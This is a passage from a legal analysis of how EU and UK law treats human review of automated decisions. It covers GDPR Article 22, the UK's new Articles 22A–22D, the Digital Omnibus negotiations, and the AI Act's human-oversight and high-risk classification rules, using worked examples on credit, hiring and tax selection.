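This is convincing for a single check. Anyone who files a tax return can expect questions about it, and nobody has a right to have their mistakes overlooked. A request for a receipt is also far less serious than one of Uber's automatic blocks.

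Delay is harder to assess because waiting two months for a refund may be a nuisance to one household and leave another unable to pay the rent. The AP's answer concerns normal cases, but in the same advice it drew a stricter test from the Ola judgment, which is whether this type of decision could affect people significantly. Under that test, the tax authority has to consider the worst effects a tool can have before an official intervenes, as well as the typical taxpayer's experience.

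The critics have the better case on repeated selection. The AP mentions a woman whose return the software selected because the tax authority had corrected an earlier one and she had deducted high medical and transport costs relative to her income. Chronically ill people may claim such costs every year, so a rule like this could select them repeatedly.

Suppose two taxpayers each have a 20% chance in any year of making a mistake that an official would find (the figures are invented). Officials check one of them once and the other five years in a row. The chance of at least one correction is 20% for the first and about 67% for the second (1 − 0.8⁵), although both are equally careful. If a correction then makes further selection more likely, the software is using a result of its own earlier selections as evidence of risk. Each official may review a return properly without noticing this pattern.

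Whether suspicion counts as an effect depends on what the person is suspected of and who learns of it. Someone selected by a rule that looks for a common mistake is not accused of anything. A fraud label is more serious, and the AP noted that the accusations in the drivers' cases could lead to a report to the licensing authority. The person has hardly suffered a significant effect if an official promptly dismisses the suspicion and no record remains, but other officials may act on the label later if it stays on file.

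Such a record may also be very hard for the person to discover. In September 2026 the Netherlands' highest administrative court ruled on a request from two people to know whether they were on the tax authority's so-called blacklists. According to Raad van State's *Minister van Financiën moet nieuw besluit nemen op AVG-verzoek en ook datakluis* (2026), the finance minister had to make a new decision on the request, partly because he had not searched a "data vault" and other restricted systems.

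Selecting people in order to help them can also have further effects. The Dutch benefits agency, which is separate from the tax authority, uses an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a large amount of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them a personal adviser. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that colleagues who investigate abuse could also read the advisers' notes. An offer of help is not a significant burden, and a human adviser talks to the parents. But if the agency used those notes to open a fraud investigation, the selection would have contributed to a much more serious consequence, and the adviser's involvement would not count as a review of it.

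## Changing the rule: the UK's Article 22A and the EU's Digital Omnibus

The judges and regulators in the earlier cases had to apply Article 22, which neither defines human involvement nor explains when a contract makes automation "necessary". The UK has since defined human involvement by statute and, in the same step, lifted the general ban on solely automated decisions. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed to clarify when automation is necessary for a contract, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law that is separate from the omnibus on the AI Act. The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate legislation, dropped the change to Article 22, as digital rights campaigners reported in early 2026. It restored a milder version in April and kept it in the June draft of its negotiating position.

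### The British definition

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the version of the regulation that Britain kept after Brexit, with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This makes the Working Party's distinction between meaningful and token involvement binding law in the UK.

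The British regulator, the ICO, regards this as clarifying what its guidance already required. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* sets out much the same test as the Working Party's. The people who designed the model do not count as involved in the decision, because they finished their work long before anyone applied.

Article 22A(2) requires anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful to consider "the extent to which the decision is reached by means of profiling". The EU text has no equivalent. In SCHUFA, the CJEU also looked at how heavily a bank relied on a profile, but it did so to decide whether the credit agency's score was itself a decision. The British provision makes such reliance relevant to whether the bank's employee was meaningfully involved. A lender whose staff almost never depart from the score should expect this to count against it. However, the Act sets no threshold,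 and profiling is only one consideration "among other things", so the involvement of a loan officer who studies every file and usually agrees with a reliable score could still be meaningful.

### What British law now allows

For most decisions, a British controller no longer needs a contract, explicit consent or a statute before it lets software decide. It needs only an ordinary legal ground for processing the data, such as its legitimate interests. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, credits the ICO with describing the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*, counts the change among the most material departures from the EU's GDPR since Brexit. If Ana's bank were British, it could use software to refuse her loan without showing that automation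 was necessary.

Article 22B keeps the ban for significant decisions based "entirely or partly" on sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin or trade union membership. A single item can be enough. If the bank's model used a union subscription shown on Ana's payslip, the bank would need her explicit consent to the use of all the personal data behind the decision. Without that consent, it would have to show that the decision was necessary for the contract or that the law required or authorised it. It would also have to show that the processing served a substantial public interest, which an ordinary lender would struggle to do.

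The ban also still applies when the controller relies on "recognised legitimate interests", a legal ground the same Act created for purposes such as preventing crime and protecting vulnerable people. Controllers using that ground do not have to carry out the usual weighing of their interests against the individual's, which is probably why Parliament did not let them use it for fully automated decisions.

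When software alone makes a significant decision, Article 22C requires the controller to tell the person about it, let them make representations and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention on request. The duty to inform is a useful addition to the three safeguards in the EU's Article 22(3), but the Act does not specify that the information must include reasons.

Article 22C also does not require the later human intervention to be meaningful. The omission stands out because the Act sets that standard for the police. A police force may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but it must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with "meaningful human involvement". Courts should read the same standard into Article 22C. Otherwise a bank could automate its refusals and satisfy the safeguard by having an employee confirm each one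 after a complaint, without reviewing it.

Parliament chose a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an officer could have intervened but never opened the file.

### The minister's powers and the ICO's guidance

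Under Article 22D, the Secretary of State can make regulations stating that certain cases do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement. The regulations can also specify which decisions have a "similarly significant" effect, add to the safeguards, and state that certain measures do not satisfy them. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations.

Ministers could use this power to supply the detail that WP251 lacks. They could specify, for example, that an employee who sees only a score is never meaningfully involved. But a minister under pressure from business could also specify that a manager's approval of a batch of five hundred rejections counts as meaningful involvement. Regulations on the safeguards may not amend Article 22C itself, but no similar limit protects the meaning of human involvement.

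The regulation-making powers took effect when the Act received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025, and the rest of section 80 took effect on 5 February 2026. According to Erskine-Fox, the new rules do not apply to earlier decisions. The ICO opened a consultation on its updated guidance on 31 March 2026. The guidance was still a draft when the ICO published its findings on recruitment. It found that many employers had wrongly classed automated rejections as human decisions.

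### The Commission's proposal

The Commission left the words "based solely on automated processing" unchanged and did not define human involvement. It concentrated on the contract exception, which the Working Party's test of less intrusive means often defeats because the controller could have asked an employee to decide. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's solution, under which the exception would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

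Under this wording, a necessary decision could be automated even if automating it was not necessary. A bank must decide whether to lend before it can sign a loan agreement, so almost any credit decision would qualify. The accompanying recital 38 would require the controller to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions, but would not require it to compare them with human review.

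Under the Commission's wording, the number of employees the supplier needed for manual checks would not have mattered in the Austrian energy case. The wording would have helped the credit agency much less, because the agency had no contract with the applicant.

Uber might gain less from the change than it would hope in the dispute over drivers' pay. It could no longer lose merely because people could set each price. But the drivers' foundation could still argue that the old tariff is a less intrusive automated solution, and the question would then be whether that tariff is equally effective.

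The Commission also proposed rewording the opening of the article. Instead of giving people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, it would say that such a decision is allowed "only where" one of the three existing exceptions applies. Logically this is still a prohibition with exceptions, and it arguably fits the CJEU's reading in SCHUFA better than the present text does. But courts tend to interpret exceptions to a right narrowly, and they would have less reason to do so if the article no longer described a right. The proposal kept the safeguards in Article 22(3), although their cross-reference to paragraph 2 would need correcting.

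### How the Council removed the change and brought it back

Cyprus, which held the Council presidency, circulated a first compromise text on 20 February 2026. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, welcomed the apparent removal of the proposed change to Article 22 in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Its later article, *The Digital Omnibus*, also reported that the proposal was "no longer present".

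Both describe the February draft correctly, but it was later changed. In the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note dated 17 April, the presidency wrote that it had "reinstated" the amendment in a different form. Article 22 would again describe a right not to be subject to automated decisions, with the same three exceptions as today. The clarification about contracts would move from the article to recital 38.

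The presidency made no further change to either provision in its June text. The Council of the EU's accompanying *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) lists 17 ways the compromise would simplify data protection and cookie rules. Automated decisions are not among them, so the presidency evidently did not see the clarification as a selling point.

The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a REGULATION OF THE EUROPEAN PARLIAMENT AND OF THE COUNCIL* (2026), the draft mandate of 22 June, still contains the recital stating that the possibility of a human decision "does not prevent the controller from taking the decision by solely automated processing". The table compares that draft with the other versions.

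| | EU today | Commission, November 2025 | Council draft, June 2026 | UK since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibited, with three exceptions | Allowed only in the same three cases | Prohibited, with the same three exceptions | Allowed with safeguards, except mainly for sensitive data |
| A human could have decided | May defeat the contract exception | Does not matter, under the article | Does not matter, under a recital | Does not matter for most decisions |
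| Definition of human involvement | None | None | None | Meaningful involvement |

Governments did not approve the June draft on schedule. Germany and seven other states asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026) by AAVIT, a Czech industry association. The Council agreed its position on 21 October, by then under the Irish presidency, and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (Council of the EU, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection").

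White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* refers to the October position, document ST 14756/26. Press coverage led with cookies, AI training and the definition of personal data. The June draft is a good guide to the governments' approach to Article 22, but anyone relying on its exact wording should check it against the October document.

### How much a recital can do

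A recital explains a regulation but has no binding force of its own, and the CJEU does not let one override the article it accompanies. Recital 38 would also be in the amending regulation's preamble, not the GDPR's, so someone reading only the GDPR could easily miss it.

Recital 38 would still carry weight, because "necessary" is open to interpretation and the Court relied on a recital when it decided in SCHUFA what "decision" means. A bank that cited recital 38 would have a respectable argument, though a less secure one than the Commission intended.

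The June draft would also reword the exception for contracts. The exception now applies where the *decision* is necessary for the contract, but under the draft it would apply where "such processing" is necessary. Read literally, those words refer to the automated processing itself, so Ana could argue that the bank must prove it needs automation. Recital 38 is supposed to exclude that reading. If the governments want the recital to work, they should restore the word "decision".

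Some supporters of reform think the Council has been too timid. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Truth on the Market, 2026), Mikolaj Barczentewicz complains that the Council cut back the statutory text and expanded the recitals. He expects data protection authorities to interpret any new exemption narrowly unless the EU also reforms how they enforce the law. His concern is fair for Article 22, because a regulator could follow the Working Party's older, stricter test and treat the recital as secondary.

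### Parliament and the remaining negotiations

The European Parliament has not adopted a position. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in late June, which MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes as largely preserving the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft. Members then tabled so many amendments that the draft report is a weak guide to the final vote. The privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 on the GDPR and online privacy alone in its *Ranking* (2026).

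Rudl reports that Parliament should settle its position in February 2027. It can begin negotiating a final text with the Council and the Commission only after that. In March 2026, national leaders asked for agreement on all pending omnibus packages by the end of that year, but this package can no longer meet that deadline. The current Article 22 remains in force throughout the EU until a new regulation applies.

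### Clearer rules or weaker protection

The British government argued that its Act would simplify the rules and encourage innovation while keeping data protection standards high, according to Solicitors Journal's *exploring the data use and access act*. The Information Commissioner, John Edwards, supported the Act overall. The European Commission argues that its own change would provide legal certainty. For the Council, the Irish minister Helen McEntee told reporters much the same about the whole package, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

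The argument from clarity is strong for the word "necessary". The Austrian authority in the energy case and the Berlin court in the solar case read it so differently that a lender cannot plan around both, although the Berlin court was applying a different part of the GDPR. But the Commission could have made the rule equally clear by adopting the Berlin court's stricter standard. It chose the clarification that allows more automation, so supporters of its proposal also have to show that people lose little by it.

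Opponents doubt this. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, lists easier automated decision-making among its objections. EDRi calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards. Turki reports on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page that a study by the European Trade Union Institute concludes that the proposal weakens employees' data rights.

For workers, the proposed limit on access requests may matter more than the change to Article 22. The Commission wanted to let controllers refuse requests from people who use the right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data". Uber argued unsuccessfully in 2021 that the drivers were abusing the GDPR, and under that wording its objection might well have succeeded. The June draft would instead require the controller to demonstrate an abusive intention, which is much better for anyone trying to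 find out whether a human really reviewed their case.

### What happens to the pretended review

Both reforms give controllers less reason to add a nominal human step. Under a ban, a controller without an exception has to choose between real review and the appearance of it. If the law lets the controller automate openly, it can acknowledge the automation and offer the safeguards. The ICO presents this to employers as a free choice between meaningful human involvement in each decision and acknowledged automation, both of which are lawful.

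Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applicants a month. The table uses invented figures to compare the work involved.

| How the lender handles refusals | Staff hours a month |
|---|---|
| An officer reviews each one for 30 minutes | 5,000 |
| An employee signs each one in 10 seconds | 28 |
| Software refuses, and an officer spends 30 minutes on each case for the 3% who ask | 150 |

When the third option, open automation, is unlawful, the lender saves nearly 5,000 hours by having staff sign decisions instead of reviewing them. Once open automation is lawful, signing saves only 122 hours compared with it, and exposes the lender to a finding that it misled its customers and denied them their safeguards. If fewer than about 56 people a month ask for a human, open automation takes fewer hours than signing.

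Opponents can cite the same figures. A lender that now reviews every refusal properly could save 4,850 hours of review by switching to software, and 9,700 of its refused applicants would never have a human look at their file. The reform is therefore a clear improvement only where the existing review is a formality. The lender also influences how many people ask for a human, because it decides how prominently to mention the option.

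Companies still have some reasons to stage a review. A company may not want to tell customers that a computer rejected them, and a nominal reviewer lets it avoid that. In Britain, the old incentive is unchanged for sensitive data. An employer whose software uses applicants' health records generally cannot reject them by software alone, so it still has a reason to get somebody to sign off on the rejections.

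## Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 22 and its British replacement, what the human does determines which rules apply to a decision. The AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), bases its rules on what the software is used for. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring, and Article 14 requires the systems behind them to allow effective human oversight, whoever makes the final decision. The provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market, must make oversight possible. The deployer, which uses the system, must find suitable people to carry it out. An amending regulation of July 2026 postponed these duties, which will apply to hiring and credit scoring from 2 December 2027.

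### What the provider has to make possible

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, whose first paragraph requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, with the help of a suitable interface. The second paragraph's aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. The risks include those from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". If the provider of a tool that ranks job applicants can foresee that busy recruiters will look only at the top of the list, it probably cannot assume that they will read every CV.

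Article 14(3) requires more oversight for systems that carry greater risks or act more independently. The provider can build the measures into the system where that is technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider of a recruitment system might hide an applicant's score until the recruiter has opened the CV, or instruct employers to check a sample of rejections every week. The hidden score is built in for every customer, but the weekly check happens only if the employer follows the instructions.

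The fourth paragraph lists five things that the people overseeing the system must be able to do. The examples in the table are invented.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Possible measure in a tool that ranks job applicants |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | A warning that the provider never tested the tool on foreign qualifications |
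| Stay aware of automation bias | A screen that shows the CV before the score |
| Interpret the output correctly | A note that a score of 70 does not mean a 70% chance of doing the job well |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A command that moves a low-ranked applicant to the interview list |
| Interrupt the system safely | A button that holds all rejections until someone restarts the tool |

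The provider must enable each of these only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a simple tool may need less than a complex one. The requirement on automation bias is the least demanding, since a recruiter can be aware of the bias and still give in to it.

Recruiters have no real power to override a ranking tool if their manager tells them never to depart from its ranking, even if the provider has supplied an override command. The Act leaves that problem to the deployer. Stopping the system also takes preparation, because an employer that pauses the tool needs another way to deal with the applications that keep arriving.

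### Two people for remote biometric identification

The fifth paragraph is the only part of Article 14 that requires a human to check an individual result before the deployer acts on it. It covers systems that identify people from biometric data without their active involvement, usually at a distance, such as stadium cameras that compare visitors' faces with a list of banned fans. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, for example by turning the visitor away.

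This rule does not cover systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of an automated border gate. Comparing a traveller's face with the photo in the passport chip is verification. If the gate also compares the face with a criminal database, it carries out remote identification.

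Uber's fraud team in Kraków also needed two people to agree before it deactivated a driver. The word "separately" makes the Act's rule stricter, because an employee who only endorses a colleague's conclusion has not verified the match separately. Article 12 also requires these systems to log who verified each match. Such a log would show that two people took part, which Uber struggled to prove, but not how carefully they checked.

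The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These are the settings in which people can lose their liberty or be refused entry to a country because of a false match. When police search recorded footage, Article 26(10) still prohibits them from making decisions with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output, so at least one human has to be involved.

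### The deployer's staff and the fines

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article takes competence and authority from the Working Party's test under the GDPR and adds training and support. It does not define support, which could reasonably include enough time and access to someone who understands the system.

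Unlike the Working Party's test, neither Article 14 nor Article 26(2) requires the overseer to consider all the relevant data about the person. Someone who competently monitors a credit model without opening any applicant's file may satisfy the AI Act but have no meaningful involvement in any single refusal.

The deployer must follow the provider's instructions but can organise its own staff as it chooses. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. Six months is short for a dispute about human involvement. Uber, for example, had to account for its reviews years later. A company that deletes its logs after six months could comply with the AI Act and still lack the evidence it needs under the GDPR.

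Standard Intelligence puts the maximum fine for a deployer that breaches Article 26 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The same limit applies to a provider that breaches Article 14. Large companies face whichever amount is higher, and small and medium-sized ones whichever is lower. The 2026 amendments extended the lower-amount rule to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the medium-sized category. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million can therefore be fined at most €3 million.

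### Oversight is compulsory even when a human decides

A controller can keep a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR by meaningfully involving a human. But according to the Commission's draft, human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a system under the AI Act, because it cannot change the provider's intended purpose for the system. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) summarises this as the absence of a "human-in-the-loop exemption".

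| | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|
| What brings the rule into play | A solely automated decision with a serious effect | An AI system intended for a high-risk use |
| Meaningful human involvement | Takes the decision outside the rule | Leaves the duty of oversight in place |
| Who has the duties | The controller | The provider and the deployer |
| Which software | Any that processes personal data | Only AI systems |
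| Highest fine for most companies | €20 million or 4% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

Article 26(11) of the AI Act helps Ana most if a loan officer properly reviewed her application, because she then has none of the safeguards in Article 22(3) of the GDPR. If the bank's model is high-risk, Article 26(11) requires the bank to tell her that it used the model. That duty covers systems that "assist in making decisions", so the bank cannot avoid it by pointing to the loan officer.

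The AI Act is also narrower because it does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, whereas Article 22 applies to any automated processing of personal data. For example, Article 14 would not apply to software that carries out a bank's rule of refusing everyone with an income below €1,500.

The AI Act and the GDPR also require different things of the human. Except for remote biometric identification, Article 14 does not require anyone to approve individual results. A system can decide thousands of cases by itself while trained staff watch for malfunctions and can stop it. That may be effective oversight, but the decisions are still solely automated, so the controller needs an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR. The AI Act leaves the GDPR's rules intact, so complying with one does not excuse a breach of the other.

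### The exemption in Article 6(3)

Annex III to the Act lists the high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, essential services and law enforcement. A system with a listed use can still escape high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out four conditions, of which the system must meet at least one:

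- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The draft guidelines interpret all four narrowly. Software that converts scanned documents into text or marks exact duplicates performs a procedural task. It no longer does so if it scores documents or labels them "useful" and "less useful", because this affects what the human then considers. A search tool that finds the relevant law for a benefits officer performs a preparatory task, unless it recommends a result in the case.

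The draft takes "materially influencing" to mean any impact on the substance of a decision. This threshold is much lower than the one in SCHUFA, where the bank had to draw strongly on the score. A recommendation that an official often rejects might not count as a decision under the GDPR but would still be too influential for the exemption.

The condition on past decisions depends directly on the quality of a human's work. The draft says that "proper" review must be meaningful and comprehensive, and must consider the evidence behind the original assessment as well as the software's finding. But the provider has to judge whether the review will meet this standard before it sells the system, when it cannot know how carefully its customers will work.

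An AI system whose use is listed in Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption in Article 6(3). This rule applies in most of the cases that also concern Article 22 of the GDPR. Systems that score credit, predict job performance or rank applicants all evaluate people, so their providers cannot use the exemption, however thoroughly a human reviews the results.

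Profiling the decision-makers has the same effect. The draft describes software that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring by methods that include evaluating its recruiters' personal characteristics. The software might otherwise qualify as a check on past decisions, but it is high-risk because it profiles the recruiters. An employer checking whether its reviewers are rubber-stamping should therefore use software that examines their decisions without evaluating their personal characteristics.

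### How the claim that a human decides comes back

The Act does not require the provider of an exempt system to build in human oversight, or the deployer to assign staff to it or tell people about the system. Both therefore benefit if the provider can present the software as only preparing for a human decision.

The draft guidelines state that a provider cannot obtain the exemption simply by adding a requirement for human involvement, but they accept that the type and degree of involvement may help to show that a system performs a procedural or preparatory task, or merely improves completed work. Freshfields notes that human involvement may also support an argument that the system does not materially influence decisions. A provider therefore has a reason to write "the recruiter always decides" in its documentation, much as a bank has a reason to put an employee's name on a refusal.

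The incentive is weaker than under Article 22, because the provider has to defend a description of what the software is for. Software that recommends whom to reject is not preparatory, however conscientious the recruiter is. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* similarly states that a hiring tool may be high-risk if its output heavily influences which candidates advance, even though a recruiter remains formally responsible.

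Providers cannot avoid the rules by dividing a system into parts that look harmless on their own. If one module extracts qualifications from CVs, another compares them with the job description and a third ranks the results, the draft treats the three modules as one system. The extraction module could qualify for the exemption if it were genuinely separate.

Summaries are harder to classify. Suppose software condenses a ten-page application into ten lines, without a score or a recommendation. A recruiter who reads only the summary will not learn what it left out, so the software has influenced the substance of the decision and, on the draft's own test, the exemption should not apply. The provider could argue that this is preparation, because summarising a document does not evaluate its author. Its best reply would be that it intends recruiters to read the full application as well, in which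 case the main question is again what the humans are supposed to do.

Nobody approves the exemption in advance. The provider assesses its own system, documents the reasons and registers the system in an EU database. A market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, can ask for the assessment, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules, but it needs some reason to investigate. The 2026 amendments removed the short summary of the provider's grounds from the registration, so the register will show which condition the provider relies on but not why the system meets it.

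### One hiring tool under both laws

A hypothetical retailer receives 2,000 applications for 20 warehouse jobs and can interview 100 applicants. It buys an AI tool that ranks applicants by likely performance. The table compares three ways of using the tool with a product that only converts CVs to text and files them by vacancy. The table treats a rejection as significantly affecting the applicant, as the Working Party's guidelines suggest.

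| What happens to the applications | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The tool rejects the 1,900 lowest-ranked | Applies, so the retailer needs an exception | High-risk |
| An employee confirms the 1,900 rejections in one click | Applies, because the involvement is token | High-risk |
| A recruiter reads all 2,000 applications and can depart from the ranking | Does not apply | High-risk |
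| Software only converts and files the CVs | Does not apply | The provider can probably claim the exemption |

The ranking tool is high-risk in every version, because recruitment is on the Act's high-risk list and the tool profiles applicants. The retailer must tell applicants about the tool and appoint trained people to oversee it. Under the GDPR, by contrast, whether a decision is solely automated depends on what the retailer's staff do.

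Suppose the retailer chooses automatic rejection and can rely on the contract exception. To meet its duties under the AI Act, it has an overseer study a random sample of 95 rejections, or 5%. The overseer notices that the tool marks down people who took time off to care for a relative, and stops the tool. This oversight is valuable because a recruiter who read the applications one at a time might have missed the pattern, just as a Dutch tax official may not notice that the software selects the same taxpayer every year. But no human has looked at the other 1,805 rejected applications, so those applicants still need the right under Article 22(3) to ask for human review.

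When the recruiter reads everything, each applicant gets a human decision, so Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply. But the bias against carers may continue unless somebody also looks at the results as a whole. The two laws complement each other because the GDPR covers the person's own case and Article 14 covers the system's behaviour.

The retailer takes on more duties if it builds the tool itself. Data Protection Report lists creating an agent to sift CVs among the steps that can turn an organisation into a provider. The retailer would then have to explain the system's limits to its own overseers, and may need information from the company behind the underlying model to do so. The 2026 amendments oblige that company to share known limitations and failure modes, unless it has clearly prohibited customers from turning its product into a high-risk system. A retailer that ignores such a prohibition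 will find it hard to meet Article 14.

### Enabling oversight without requiring it to work

The main criticism of Article 14 is that it regulates the conditions for oversight and not the result. A provider can supply a clear manual, a warning about automation bias and a working override command, and an employer can give a trained recruiter the authority to override the system. If the recruiter then accepts every ranking, including the mistaken ones, neither company has clearly broken the law.

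Levitina argues that both the GDPR and the AI Act neglect the quality of human oversight, and calls for continuous and rigorous assessment of its effectiveness. She warns that oversight without such assessment could even make matters worse for the people affected. She also wants organisations to set criteria for reviewers' competence, knowledge and moral character. Moral character would be very hard to assess fairly, but an employer can test whether a reviewer spots mistakes.

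Others find the deployer's duties too vague. *Human oversight of AI systems*, from In Principle, says the Act is clear about its aims but less clear about what organisations that use AI must do. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams point to an organisational chart as proof that they have assigned oversight. A chart can show who is responsible, but not whether that person has any training or time.

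One reply relies on the word "effectively" in Article 14(1). If overseers predictably miss serious errors because of how the provider designed the screen, a regulator could say that nobody can effectively oversee the system. This reading is sensible, and the GDPR's distinction between meaningful and token involvement could support it. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggests that organisations take cues from the GDPR. But a provider that has enabled all five abilities in paragraph 4 will argue that it has complied, and the more detailed text will support that argument.

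The Act makes the deployer responsible for assigning suitable people to oversight, which is fair because a provider does not control its customers' staffing. But the Act does not expressly require the deployer to measure how many errors those people catch, even though the deployer employs them and sees the results.

The best reply is that oversight is only one safeguard among several. The Act also regulates the system's data, accuracy and risk management, so less should depend on an alert human. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, takes a similar view. It says oversight is no "silver bullet" and that a system needing frequent human correction should not go into use until its designers have fixed it. This is convincing for systems that make many mistakes, but it helps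 someone like Ana less, because even a very accurate credit model will refuse her if it attributes another person's phone bill to her.

Articles 14 and 26 do not require anyone to test overseers and record the results. This gap is more serious than the lack of a fixed pass mark, which would be hard to justify across uses as different as hiring and border control. The law could require testing without setting a pass mark, though no law could guarantee that people catch every error.

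### The timetable after the 2026 omnibus

The rules on high-risk systems were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. Parliament and the Council failed to agree in April 2026 but reached a deal in May, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Parliament approved the deal in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

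The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. The legislators did not postpone the right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems. But that right depends on the rules that define a high-risk system, which they did postpone, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use it before December 2027.

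The omnibus did not amend Article 14, Article 26 or the exemption in Article 6(3). It changed Article 6 only for AI in products. Fewer components now count as safety components, and a product that needs an outside assessment solely for risks unrelated to health and safety no longer makes its AI high-risk. The Commission may limit Article 14 for some products where other EU legislation protects people at least as well. Machinery will follow its own safety rules, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to them.

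The more general duty in Article 4 is now weaker. It used to require organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it sufficiently. They now have to "take measures to support" that understanding and need not guarantee any particular level. Fazlioglu, in *Rewriting the rules of AI*, describes the requirement as softened. In 2024, Levitina had counted the original duty among the Act's advances over the GDPR. Article 26(2) still requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to have the necessary competence and training, so the change matters most for staff who use other AI systems.

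The rules for older systems create a larger gap. A high-risk system already on the market before the new date stays outside the rules unless its design changes significantly later, and its provider may keep selling copies of the same model. If the retailer's ranking tool goes on sale in November 2027, Articles 14 and 26 may not apply to it for years. It is unclear whether retraining it on new data would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

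### Standards and guidelines

The legislators justified the delay mainly by the lack of technical standards and of national authorities to enforce the rules. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a provider that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. It could address much of the criticism of Article 14 if it required providers to test whether people using the interface notice errors. If it required only a manual and a stop button, providers would get the same legal presumption without doing such tests.

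The Commission's guidelines on high-risk classification are also late. The Act required them by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published a draft on 19 May. It extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*. The strict reading of Article 6(3) therefore comes from a draft, and even the final guidelines will not bind the courts.

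Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) notes that the draft covers only classification and that guidance on compliance will follow. The Act already required guidelines on the provider's duties, including Article 14, and the omnibus extended that requirement to the deployer's duties in Article 26. The Commission could use these guidelines to specify what "support" means and what evidence a deployer should keep.

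## What regulators ask of a reviewer, and the experimental evidence

Data protection authorities have already specified much of what the AI Act leaves open about reviewers. The Dutch, Spanish and EU-level authorities largely agree that a reviewer should have information the software lacks, the authority to overrule it, the competence to know when to do so, and enough time. They also want the organisation to check whether the review works. This guidance does not bind courts. Experiments give good reason to fear that reviewers will accept wrong outputs, but they provide less evidence that the measures the authorities recommend work.

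### The Dutch, Spanish and EU guidance

The AP published its final guidance on 23 July 2025, after consulting on the March draft. It kept the draft's four headings.

| Heading | What the organisation should consider |
|---|---|
| Human | Whether reviewers can weigh circumstances the software ignores, and understand both the decision and the software |
| Technology and design | How the screen, the order of the data and routine influence reviewers |
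| Process | When reviewers step in, and with how much time, authority and support |
| Governance | Written policy, training, testing and monitoring, with the organisation keeping the final responsibility |

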